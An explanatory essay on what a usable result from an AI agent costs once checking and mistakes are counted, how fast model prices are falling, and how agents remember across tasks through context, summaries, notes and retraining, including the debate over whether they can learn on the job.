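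## What a completed task costs

Companies that sell models advertise a price per token, but tokens can be a small part of what a firm spends to get one usable result. If a clerk can't rely on an agent's account of its own work, she has to open the documents herself, and the firm pays for her time. It also pays for the attempts she rejects and the mistakes she misses.

### Adding up the bill

Suppose an accounts department needs to reconcile a supplier's account for a whole quarter, and an outside bookkeeper would charge $150. An agent reads 2 million tokens at $5 per million, because the harness sends the growing text back to the model at every step. It writes another 200,000 tokens at $25 per million. That comes to $15, and searches in a paid database add $5, so one run costs $20. (All of these numbers are invented.)

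The tools an agent uses can cost much more than its tokens. When METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, computing time for the agents' experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its harness was wasteful because it gave the agents constant access to four powerful machines.

A clerk then spends $25 worth of time checking the agent's work. If she finds a mistake, the agent starts again and the firm pays for another run and another check. If she misses one, the firm might pay a bill twice and lose $1,000.

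Let c be the cost of a run and v the cost of a check. The agent succeeds with probability p, the clerk accepts a wrong result with probability q, and each wrong result she accepts costs the firm L. An attempt then costs c + v, plus an average loss of L(1 − p)q. The chance that she accepts the result is p + (1 − p)q. Dividing the first by the second gives:

expected cost per accepted result = (c + v + L(1 − p)q) / (p + (1 − p)q)

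The formula assumes that she never rejects correct work and that each attempt is independent of the last.

If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the clerk misses one wrong result in ten, an accepted result costs about $79, little more than half the bookkeeper's price. If the agent succeeds only half the time, an accepted result costs about $173. The two options cost the same at a success rate of about 55%. This comparison is fair only if the $150 also covers the cost of the bookkeeper's mistakes and of checking for them.

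### When checking matters more than token prices

At an 80% success rate, cutting the cost of a run from $20 to $10 would reduce the cost of an accepted result from $79 to $67. Even if runs were free, an accepted result would cost $55, because the firm would still pay for checks and missed mistakes.

If the documents are messy and a proper check takes $100 worth of time, an accepted result costs $171, which is more than the bookkeeper charges. Making the runs free would lower that only to $146. The same percentage cut saves more on the larger cost, so once the check costs several times as much as the run, a firm gains more from work that is easy to check than from cheaper tokens.

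The clerk could also check less carefully, but then she would miss more. This table compares three levels of checking for an agent that costs $20 a run and succeeds 80% of the time:

| Checking | Cost per accepted result if a missed mistake costs $50 | If it costs $1,000 | If it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so every mistake gets through | $30 | $220 | $2,020 |
| A $25 check that misses 10% of mistakes | $56 | $79 | $299 |
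| A $50 check that misses 2% of mistakes | $87 | $92 | $137 |

If mistakes cost little, the firm should skip the check and accept them. If a mistake could cost $10,000, the most expensive check gives the lowest total cost, and it is the only check that makes the agent cheaper than the bookkeeper.

### When retries don't help

Assuming that attempts are independent may make the agent look better than it is, because agents fail some tasks every time, as METR found with GPT-5.

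An agent might always get the same 80% of accounts right and always get the other 20% wrong. Each account in the first group costs $45 for one run and one check. The agent repeats each account in the second group until the clerk misses the mistake, which takes ten attempts on average. Including the $1,000 loss from the missed mistake, an account in this group costs an average of $1,450. The average across all accounts is $326, although the agent's success rate is still 80%.

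The department can avoid this problem by sending an account to the bookkeeper as soon as the clerk rejects the agent's first attempt. The average cost is then $92, whether or not the agent's failures are independent. That is slightly more than $79, but the department no longer has to know whether the failures are independent.

### Cheaper runs and longer tasks

A lower price also does less than one might expect to make long tasks affordable. Under the half-life model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, the number of attempts needed doubles with every extra half-life. If a run costs r for each hour that the task would take a person, and a person costs w per hour, the agent is cheaper only on tasks shorter than:

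t = T50 × log2(w / r)

An agent with a two-hour half-life that costs $10 an hour to run is cheaper than a person paid $120 an hour on tasks of up to about 7 hours. Cutting the run cost to $1 an hour would extend that to about 14 hours, and so would doubling the half-life to four hours. These figures exclude the cost of checking the agent's work.

Real agents probably face a less strict limit, because their success rate falls more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. If run costs grew in proportion to task length and retries were independent, then at the success rates OpenAI reported for October 2026, an hour of successful work would cost about a third more on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones. Under the half-life model, the cost would more than double.

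### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of the fall in AI prices differ enormously, mostly because they hold different things constant.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell by a factor of about five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model needed to complete the test by the lowest price per token available at the time. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and more competition.

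The evidence on falling prices is much better for answering questions than for the work agents do. On difficult science questions, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, the estimated fall was a factor of 4.7 a year, but that estimate came from only 13 data points, and the interval ranged from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

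*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates price changes across the whole market, much as a statistical agency might. It uses 21,024 list prices and combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a particular model fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for capability, the price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

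The difference arises because companies rarely cut the price of an old model. They release a better one at a similar price, so customers benefit only if they switch. The adjusted price therefore fell in jumps, and half the total drop came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. It didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

A 40% fall divides the price by about 1.7, far less than five or ten. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, whereas Zhu includes every model on sale. A firm that regularly tests new models and always switches to the cheapest adequate one should expect savings closer to Gundlach's estimate, while a firm that never switches will save very little.

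Zhu's figure also depends heavily on which benchmarks he uses. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones show a pattern that could mean models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it lowers the estimated annual fall in price to around 30%.

Completed tasks may not be getting cheaper even if tokens are, because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. Zhu tried to measure the price per task but couldn't tell from his data whether it had risen or fallen. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to every earlier month. He has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the first version of his paper.

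Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI make a bolder estimate. They look for the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and find that its cost has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. In September 2026, Epoch AI presented this as a faster fall in cost than that of any other transformative technology. Zhu's data can't test this estimate either, because he had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data.

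### Why bills rise anyway

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of a fixed score fell fast. Both trends are possible because a small improvement on the best score can take much more computing. In their example, the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much of it, so the total cost rises tenfold. They cite OpenAI's o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on an early ARC test.

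With an agent, several of these increases multiply. If token prices halve but the model reasons for twice as long at each step, takes three times as many steps and runs alongside a second copy of itself, the bill is six times as large. People also give better agents harder assignments. If a department that once had an agent process one invoice now has it process a whole quarter's, it would be misleading to call the larger bill a price rise, because the department is buying more work.

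A more expensive model can also cost less per accepted result. In the quarterly account example, with the $25 check and the $1,000 loss, a model that costs $2 a run and succeeds 60% of the time costs about $105 per accepted result. One that costs $40 a run and succeeds 95% of the time costs about $73. The second model's runs cost 20 times as much, but fewer of them fail, so the clerk wastes less time and fewer mistakes get through.

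Higher spending also makes progress on benchmarks look faster than it is for a customer with a fixed budget. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate roughly half of the improvement with higher spending. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and programming, where the best models' scores improved 12–14% faster than cost-adjusted scores.

### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of longer horizons

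METR's chart shows the length of tasks that agents can do, but not what those tasks cost. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) argues that some of the growth in time horizons comes from ever higher spending. If so, the chart shows what agents can do when cost is no concern, much as Formula 1 does for cars.

Ord calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing what it spends on a task by the time the task would take a person, so a $20 attempt at a two-hour task costs $10 an hour. He took the costs from a METR graph of how each model's time horizon grew as it spent more. Each model had a level of spending at which its hourly cost was lowest. Beyond that level, each additional dollar extended the horizon by less, until the horizon stopped growing.

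At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with about $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where half of its attempts would fail.

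Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their sweet spots. Ord concluded that the use of agents in real work would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He called the evidence moderate. The graph covered few models, and METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so the true costs of those models may have been several times lower.

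Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, which can't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of three. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of five to ten a year. At the faster rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

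The two sides agree on some points. Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and that customers pay for those steps every time, whereas a company can spread the cost of training over all its users. It also warns that the fall in costs may slow. Small models can be cheaply trained to imitate large ones, but they tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, and a model below a certain size probably can't be a capable agent.

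An employer needs to know how long it will take an agent to go from first managing a job to doing it for less than a person would. At its limit, o3 cost about three times as much as an engineer. If costs fall tenfold a year, that gap closes in under six months; if they fall fivefold, it closes in about eight months. At the 40% annual decline that Zhu found across the market, it would take about two years. For a job that starts at 100 times the human price, the wait would be two years at the tenfold rate and nine years at Zhu's.

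Epoch is right that the high cost of any particular task is temporary, as long as prices keep falling. But the lag could still be growing, as Ord claims, if each new record starts at a higher multiple of the human price than the last. If that multiple doubled every year while costs fell tenfold, the wait for AI to match the human price would grow by three or four months each year. Ord has data on only a few models, some with doubtful prices, which isn't enough to show that the lag is growing.

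METR's July 2026 experiment offers newer evidence on one kind of work, speeding up the training of a small language model. People compete at this in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. From interviews with two regular contributors, METR estimated that making the training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of skilled labour, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then had agents work on the same problem and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which people make more progress than agents for the same money.

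The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR tested them again. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, then stopped finding new ones. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly gathers the ones within reach and spending another $1,000 doesn't help it reach the rest.

A sensible manager would switch from the agent to people before the agent reached its expenditure horizon, as soon as the next dollar would buy more work from a person. The estimate of human costs is rough, though METR expects this to affect the dollar figures more than the agents' ranking. The comparison is also between agents working alone and people working alone, and the cheapest arrangement may well be a person who uses an agent.

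### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI has some of the largest known bills for agents. It reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run them. The Rundown AI puts the figure for researchers at the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. By October, OpenAI's figures had risen to $2,400 for the median and $23,000 for the 90th percentile.

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 a day would pay for 16 hours of skilled work, or two working days. The heaviest users raise the average above that. If a tenth of the researchers use at least $23,000 and half use at least $2,400, the average is at least $3,260.

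These figures use the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and The Rundown AI notes that the company doesn't disclose its own computing costs. Those are presumably lower, though any chips its researchers use can't serve paying customers at the same time.

The median also rose suddenly. A chart reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison shows it close to zero in February, at about $150 in June, and at roughly $600 by late August. Falling token prices would have lowered the median, so the increase must come from using more tokens or more expensive ones. OpenAI reports that the median user in its research department produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in legal.

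None of this gives a cost per completed task, which would require knowing how many results researchers accepted and how many hours they spent checking. OpenAI also reports how many eight-hour days its agents run, but an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. Researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to stop using an agent when a person would be better value. The spending does show that OpenAI is willing to devote a lot of scarce computing to agents that still fail at more than half of its longer tasks.

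### Limits on supply

An agent's price also depends on demand for the chips it runs on. While an agent runs, the chips must keep its working text in fast memory, and longer runs take up more of it. Memory can therefore limit how many agents the chips can run, even when there is processing power to spare.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running at once, if they use leading models. The top of that range is more than the number of workers in the United States. With efficient open models, which anyone can download and run, the number would be in the billions.

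Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. By comparison, the median OpenAI researcher's usage grew about fourfold between mid-August and October. OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, but if even a modest share of firms followed them, demand would soon grow faster than the supply of chips.

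Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power soon if current trends continue, particularly for the long-running work that agents do. It predicts that the price of the best models would rise, and customers unwilling to pay it would move to smaller models. Those smaller models would keep improving, so ordinary users wouldn't necessarily lose any capabilities they already had.

A shortage may already have contributed to the pause in falling prices that Zhu found in early 2026, but his data can't show whether it did. The earlier drops came from cheap new models, and fewer of those may have been released. List prices may also not reflect a shortage, since a company short of chips can limit each customer's usage instead of raising prices.

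If the cost of a run doubled from $20 to $40, an accepted result would cost the department with the quarterly account $104 instead of $79, still well below the bookkeeper's $150. A firm whose agents already cost nearly as much as people would have to return the work to people. The companies that build the models would be in a better position. The Rundown AI sees their large computing budgets as a possible competitive advantage, and in a shortage they could reserve chips for their own researchers before selling the rest.

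## What agents remember and whether they learn on the job

The shortage of memory on the chips gives companies a reason to keep the text in an agent's context window short. But any text that drops out of the window is lost unless the harness has saved it elsewhere.

Suppose a property company emails the accounts department on Monday. It wants a separate bill for each of its buildings, except for the two in Leeds, which share a budget. The agent reads the email and gets Monday's bills right. On Friday, it has to prepare the next set. The request could still be available in any of five places:

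| Where the request is | How the agent gets it back | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the context window, word for word | It is already in front of the model | The model processes the whole week's text | The model overlooks it |
| In a summary of the week | The summary is in the context window | Writing the summary | The summary omits the Leeds exception |
| In a notes file | The harness loads the file, or the agent opens it | A few tokens per step | The agent never wrote the note, or it is out of date |
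| In a searchable database | A search adds the closest matches to the context window | Running searches and reading the results | The search returns the wrong notes |
| In the model's own parameters | The model needs no lookup | A training run and a separate version of the model | The model loses earlier abilities |

### Keeping the whole week

The simplest way for an agent to remember is to delete nothing. An email it read on Monday is still available on Friday, along with everything it has read and written since.

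The computation this requires grows quickly because of attention, the step in which a language model calculates, for every token, how relevant each earlier token is. In the standard design, a text of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 comparisons. A text of 10,000 tokens needs 50 million, and one ten times as long needs 5 billion, a hundred times as many.

To avoid repeating this work at every step, the system saves intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. The model then only has to compare each new token with the ones before it. On long runs, this cache fills the chips' memory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that this storage was one reason long contexts were hard to offer.

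The customer also pays for the length. If the week's text is 300,000 tokens long and Friday's job takes 40 steps, the model processes 12 million tokens, which would cost $60 at $5 per million. Companies often charge less for cached text, and a 90% discount would cut the cost to $6. A 40-token note about the buildings would cost less than a cent over the same 40 steps, even without the discount.

Having the email in the context window doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, first with 32,000 tokens of text (about 24,000 words) and then with 128,000. The median loss of accuracy was 10.4 percentage points. Most models also made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of made-up answers rose from 3% to 12%.

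Models do worse on longer texts partly because the right passage is harder to find, but length also seems to hurt by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models did worse on longer inputs even when they had retrieved all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. That study covered only five models and four tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports a similar decline across 18 models, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for retrieving text, so it benefits if people distrust long contexts, but the other two studies found similar declines.

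Amodei thinks companies can fix this by training models on longer texts. He told Patel that a model may do worse on long texts if it was trained on short ones and then offered with a much longer window. If he is right, the losses should shrink. All three tests predate the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show whether that has happened.

### What a summary leaves out

The harness can also condense older text through compaction. In the version that *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, when the room left in the context window falls below a set level, the harness prompts the model to summarise whatever it will need to finish the task. The agent then continues with the summary and the exact text of its most recent steps.

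According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now a routine part of long tasks. Earlier harnesses used cruder rules, such as deleting the oldest messages first, so Monday's email would have been among the first messages deleted.

A summary is safer than that, but it isn't guaranteed to keep what matters. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short proof. If two versions of the week differ only in whether the client mentioned Leeds, and the model summarises both as "wants a separate bill for each building", an agent with only the summary can't tell which week it had. It will treat the Leeds buildings the same way both times and be wrong once. A longer summary makes this less likely, but only a model that knew in advance what Friday's job would require could be sure of keeping the right details.

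The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. Summaries can work very well, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 using a harness with two features, one of which was compaction. But it is easier to tell what will matter later in a puzzle game than in a week's correspondence.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on how summarizing an agent's history affects its next action. Each time the harness compacted the text, the researchers prepared four versions of the agent's memory: the full history, the previous summary followed by the new events in full, an updated summary that covered the new events, and the previous summary without them. They had the model choose its next action 24 times from each version. The new events affected the agent's decisions differently when they were summarized than when they were kept in full. The researchers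 couldn't fully separate the possible causes. The summary may have left something out or misstated the agent's progress, or the model may have made poor use of what the summary kept.

The reasons for decisions seem especially easy to lose in compaction. In an essay on when AGI might arrive, Patel (2025) describes programming with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He and the agent would work out an improvement, and after compaction the agent would often undo it because the summary left out the reason for it. An agent that remembers "Leeds buildings on one bill" but not the shared budget could make a similar mistake and split the bill to tidy it up.

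### Notes and databases

An agent can also write the request down. On Monday it adds a line to a file about the client, and on Friday the harness puts the file into the context window. The note costs almost nothing, a clerk can read and correct it, and it still works if the department switches models.

Companies already sell agents that store memories and "skills", which are reusable instructions for a type of task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on linked professional assignments, gives Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as examples. Both have built-in procedures for storing this material, and the agent can choose what to keep within those procedures.

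The agent has to recognise on Monday that the request will matter again, though the client's email might have been about one month's bills or all future ones. If the client phones on Thursday to say that the Leeds buildings now have separate budgets, the note will be wrong, and the agent will confidently follow it until somebody updates it.

When an agent has thousands of notes, the harness can't load them all, so the agent has to search them. A keyword search ranks notes by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Other systems convert the query and each note into long lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. They then look for the notes whose lists are closest to the query's.

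A database keeps everything word for word, but the agent still has to find the right entry. *Slipstream* warns that retrieval can be brittle when the stored entries are noisy or similar, as they would be in an accounts department. A search for "prepare Friday's bills" might return a dozen old emails about bills and miss the one about buildings.

The request therefore affects Friday's work only if the agent stores it, finds it and applies it. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three work about 86% of the time. A better database improves only the agent's ability to find the request.

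*MemoryArena* (2026) tests agents on linked tasks over several sessions, where later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Leading memory methods had low success rates.

*Harness the Memory* (2026) used part of that test to compare several types of memory store. On 270 group travel plans, every type scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. But the agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model that might have failed at the planning even with a perfect memory. The result shows that a better store can't make up for a weak model, but not which store a strong model should use.

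### Why retraining makes models forget

The department could instead train the model on Monday's email. The request would then be in the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, and the agent wouldn't need to look it up. The department would need its own version of the model, since other customers shouldn't get bills split by building. It would also have to pay for more training whenever a client changed its mind.

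A bigger problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model could already do. Researchers described it in neural networks in 1989. It happens because the same parameters serve many purposes.

A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how training on a new question can spoil the answer to an old one. It answers the old question by adding the two numbers. Both are 5, so it correctly answers 10. The new question uses only the first number, and the right answer is 9. Training on the new question raises the first number to 9, so the model now answers 14 to the old question. Setting the numbers to 9 and 1 would have answered both questions correctly, but training on the new question alone doesn't change the second number.

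Developers can prevent this by mixing old material into the new training, a method called replay. In the toy model, training on both questions would give 9 and 1. But a model that learned something every day would have more and more to replay. Leading models also go through several rounds of training for different purposes, so developers would have to decide what to replay from each.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to limit the damage by changing very few parameters at a time. They replaced part of one layer of a small language model with a memory of a million slots. Each token uses only a tiny fraction of them. Some slots help with almost everything, such as grammar, and changing those would do widespread harm. The researchers therefore looked for slots that a new fact used heavily but ordinary text seldom used. They scored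 each slot as follows:

score = (slot's share of all memory use for the new fact) × log(1,001 / (n + 1))

n is the number of batches of ordinary text, out of 1,000, that also used the slot. A slot that all 1,000 used scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If only ten used it, the logarithm is about 4.5. Training then changed the 500 highest-scoring slots and left the rest of the model unchanged.

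The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on other factual questions. After ordinary retraining of the whole model, its score on those questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on instead, it fell by 71%. With sparse memory finetuning it fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other two methods.

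That is a large improvement, but the model had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and the new material consisted of facts. The Leeds request is also a fact, so this method might suit it, but learning to write the kind of letter a particular client likes is a different problem. Even an 11% loss would be serious if it recurred with every thousand facts, and the experiment was too short to show whether it would.

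Lin and colleagues built their model with the memory already in it. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding one to already-trained models, which also learned new facts with little forgetting. Retraining the whole model taught it less and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning.

Other researchers want to change how models learn. A language model currently learns slowly in training and quickly, but temporarily, from the text in its context window. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe both as the same kind of process at different levels, and propose models with more levels. Their HOPE module can modify itself as it processes text, and they report "promising results" in continual learning and on long texts, though this is still some way from an agent that learns a job. AISI suggests watching for methods that let models adapt their own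 parameters, especially once those methods move beyond laboratory demonstrations.

### Agents that play the same game ten times

Agents can still get better at a task without any change to the model, if they use their records well. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 20 text-based games whose rules the players had to discover. Many of the rules defy common sense, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. In one game, working hard doesn't lead to promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps.

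Each agent played each game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest games. The researchers repeated this three times per game, wiping the agent's memory before each new series. They also recruited college students, 21 to 30 for each game. The table gives some of the scores, converted to a common scale. The last column compares each player's first few rounds with their last few.

| Player | Average score | Best score | Improvement |
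|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no memory of earlier rounds | 36.6 | 53.4 | −5.1 |
| Opus 5, full record of earlier rounds | 48.2 | 60.9 | +11.4 |
| Opus 5 in OpenCode | 53.8 | 74.5 | +21.3 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 62.3 | 81.8 | +27.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 56.1 | 76.2 | +23.8 |
| Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 61.0 | 80.1 | +23.0 |
| Top student in each game | 53.5 | 84.3 | +21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 47.1 | 75.1 | +17.1 |

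The first two rows are the clearest test of memory because they differ only in the record of earlier rounds. Without that record, Opus 5 didn't improve. The agent learned much more in OpenCode and Claude Code, which are general harnesses that let it decide when to review earlier feedback, run calculations or check a plan.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students reached higher scores than any agent. This comparison favours the students because the researchers picked each game's highest scorer after the fact, so some may have been lucky, while the agents' scores are averages over three attempts. An employer also could not hire a different top performer for every task. The top five students, still roughly the best fifth of players, had lower best scores than Astra and Opus 5.5, and even the top students had lower average scores.

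The students explored more than the agents, which tended to find something that worked fairly well and stick to it. In the games that stayed the same from round to round, the students' sequences of actions varied more. After a round that went worse than the one before, the top three students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

Bad notes can make this worse. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one method had the agent turn its experience into instructions for itself. After a single combination failed, the agent wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have checked how little evidence there was for the rule. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record beat every method of condensing it into lessons. With Opus 5, though, the method that produced the bad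 rule scored higher on average than the full record.

In half of the games, the characters or layout could also change between rounds while the rules stayed the same. When they did, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 points per round to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. A firm would notice this difference whenever it took on a new client.

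The benefit of memory can be much smaller on other tasks. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tested agents on tasks from psychology experiments. On the 17 tasks with a clearly best choice, agents with memory made that choice an average of 7.5 percentage points more often than an agent without memory (95% interval 3.0 to 12.3).

### Linked assignments from real jobs

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a chip design. The agent lists the bug fixes that affect the team's chips, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check the design's security and write a notice for customers.

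An assignment passes only if the work meets every requirement on its checklist, which averages about 27 items. If the agent fails one, the task ends and the remaining assignments count as failures. In one version of the test, the agent gets feedback about the general area of its mistake and can try once more.

Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 42.2% of assignments without feedback and 47.7% with it. With feedback, it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The evaluation didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

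Opus 5's pass rate fell from 86% on the first assignment to 23% on the fifth, mostly because one failure ends the task. Of the tasks in which it passed the first assignment, it also passed the second in 66%. The equivalent figures for the next three assignments were 69%, 85% and 70%, which don't show the agent getting steadily worse. They aren't evidence of learning either, because the tasks that reach the later assignments are probably the ones that suit it.

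The researchers also didn't test an agent with its memory wiped between tasks, so the results can't show how much memory contributed. The choice of harness did matter, since with feedback the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in one harness and 16.8% in another, but the harnesses differ in more than how they store experience.

### Patel's saxophone student

Patel thinks language models can't replace employees because they don't learn on the job. By June 2025, he had spent over 100 hours trying to get models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated their work five out of ten. He still hired people because his editors notice small things, work out what his audience likes and keep improving, while a model stays as good as it was on the first day.

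Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Patel argues that nobody will learn the instrument from the notes, however good they become.

He accepts that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs, then improved after he rewrote its work and explained why. But the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended, and he doubts that a written summary could preserve this kind of learning outside software engineering. He wrote that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

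Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents lack continual learning and that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". He thought it would take about a decade to fix this and their other shortcomings.

An agent with a notes file can remember the Leeds request, so Karpathy's complaint, taken literally, doesn't apply to it. Patel's argument is harder to answer because it concerns knowledge that nobody can write down, though its strength depends on the job. The client's billing preference and the rules of Li and colleagues' games can each be written in a sentence, so success with either doesn't refute him. An editor's sense of which joke to cut may be impossible to write down.

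### Is a long memory enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's essay that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning. People notice when something goes well or badly and adjust. An AI could do the same, but current models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn the same thing. Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree, and models are improving on both. He also thinks that a little extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that in programming, agents usually fail for reasons other than a lack of learning.

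Another commenter, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, described how frequent updates might substitute for learning on the job. Developers could retrain a model every week, and eventually every day, on data that included more and more of its real work. That would be clumsy, but it might do until somebody found a better method. The obvious obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, since each update could damage what the model had learned from earlier ones.

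In his interview with Patel, Amodei argued that agents may not need to learn on the job. He said that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that the context window adds a weaker, shorter-term version of on-the-job learning. He thought these two might be enough to produce his "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get most of the way there. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

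Amodei's best example was programming. He said few Claude Code users complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel answered that programmers are a special case, because a project's code already records much of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei took this as support for his own view, saying that the model reads the code and understands in one session what a new employee might need six months to learn.

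They are both right about programming, but it is unclear how many other jobs have such good records. An accounts department has years of invoices and emails, but it may have no record of why the senior clerk always phones one client before sending a large bill.

Amodei also said that a million tokens could hold days or weeks of human learning. This is about right for reading. At 250 words a minute, a person would read 750,000 words, or roughly a million tokens, in just over six eight-hour days. Six months of reading at that pace would come to about 20 million tokens, and processing them with standard attention takes 400 times as many comparisons as processing one million. Nobody needs to remember six months word for word, but keeping a shorter record again means having to choose what to leave out.

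Frequent new models can improve an agent's general skill. A model released in the spring may be better at arithmetic and at spotting odd invoices, but it will lack local facts, such as those about Leeds, unless it reads the old model's notes. Even with a better model and those notes, the agent would still lack the skill a person develops by doing one job for a long time, which is the part Patel cares about.

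### Eight weeks in the same job

Patel's and Amodei's forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. That December, he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress, but thought that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. In February 2026, Amodei guessed, with about 50/50 odds, that an AI video editor could match a person with six months' experience within one to three years. He was almost certain that it would happen within ten.

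They disagree more about what agents can do in the meantime, and this can be tested. If Patel is right, an agent in a new job should improve for a few days as it writes down the obvious preferences, then stop improving, while a person in the same job keeps getting better. If large contexts and good notes are enough, the agent should keep improving for weeks, as the person does.

Neither experiment on repeated work settles this. Li and colleagues' agents played each game at most ten times in a row. Opus 5's longest run through *Continual Learning Exam* took about 59 hours of working time, but that time was spread over 120 different tasks.

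An accounts department could run a rough version of the test on its own. It would give a new clerk and an agent similar clients and the same corrections for eight weeks, and count the bills that needed correcting each week. A second copy of the agent would do the same work, but the department would delete its notes every Monday. The model would have to stay the same throughout.

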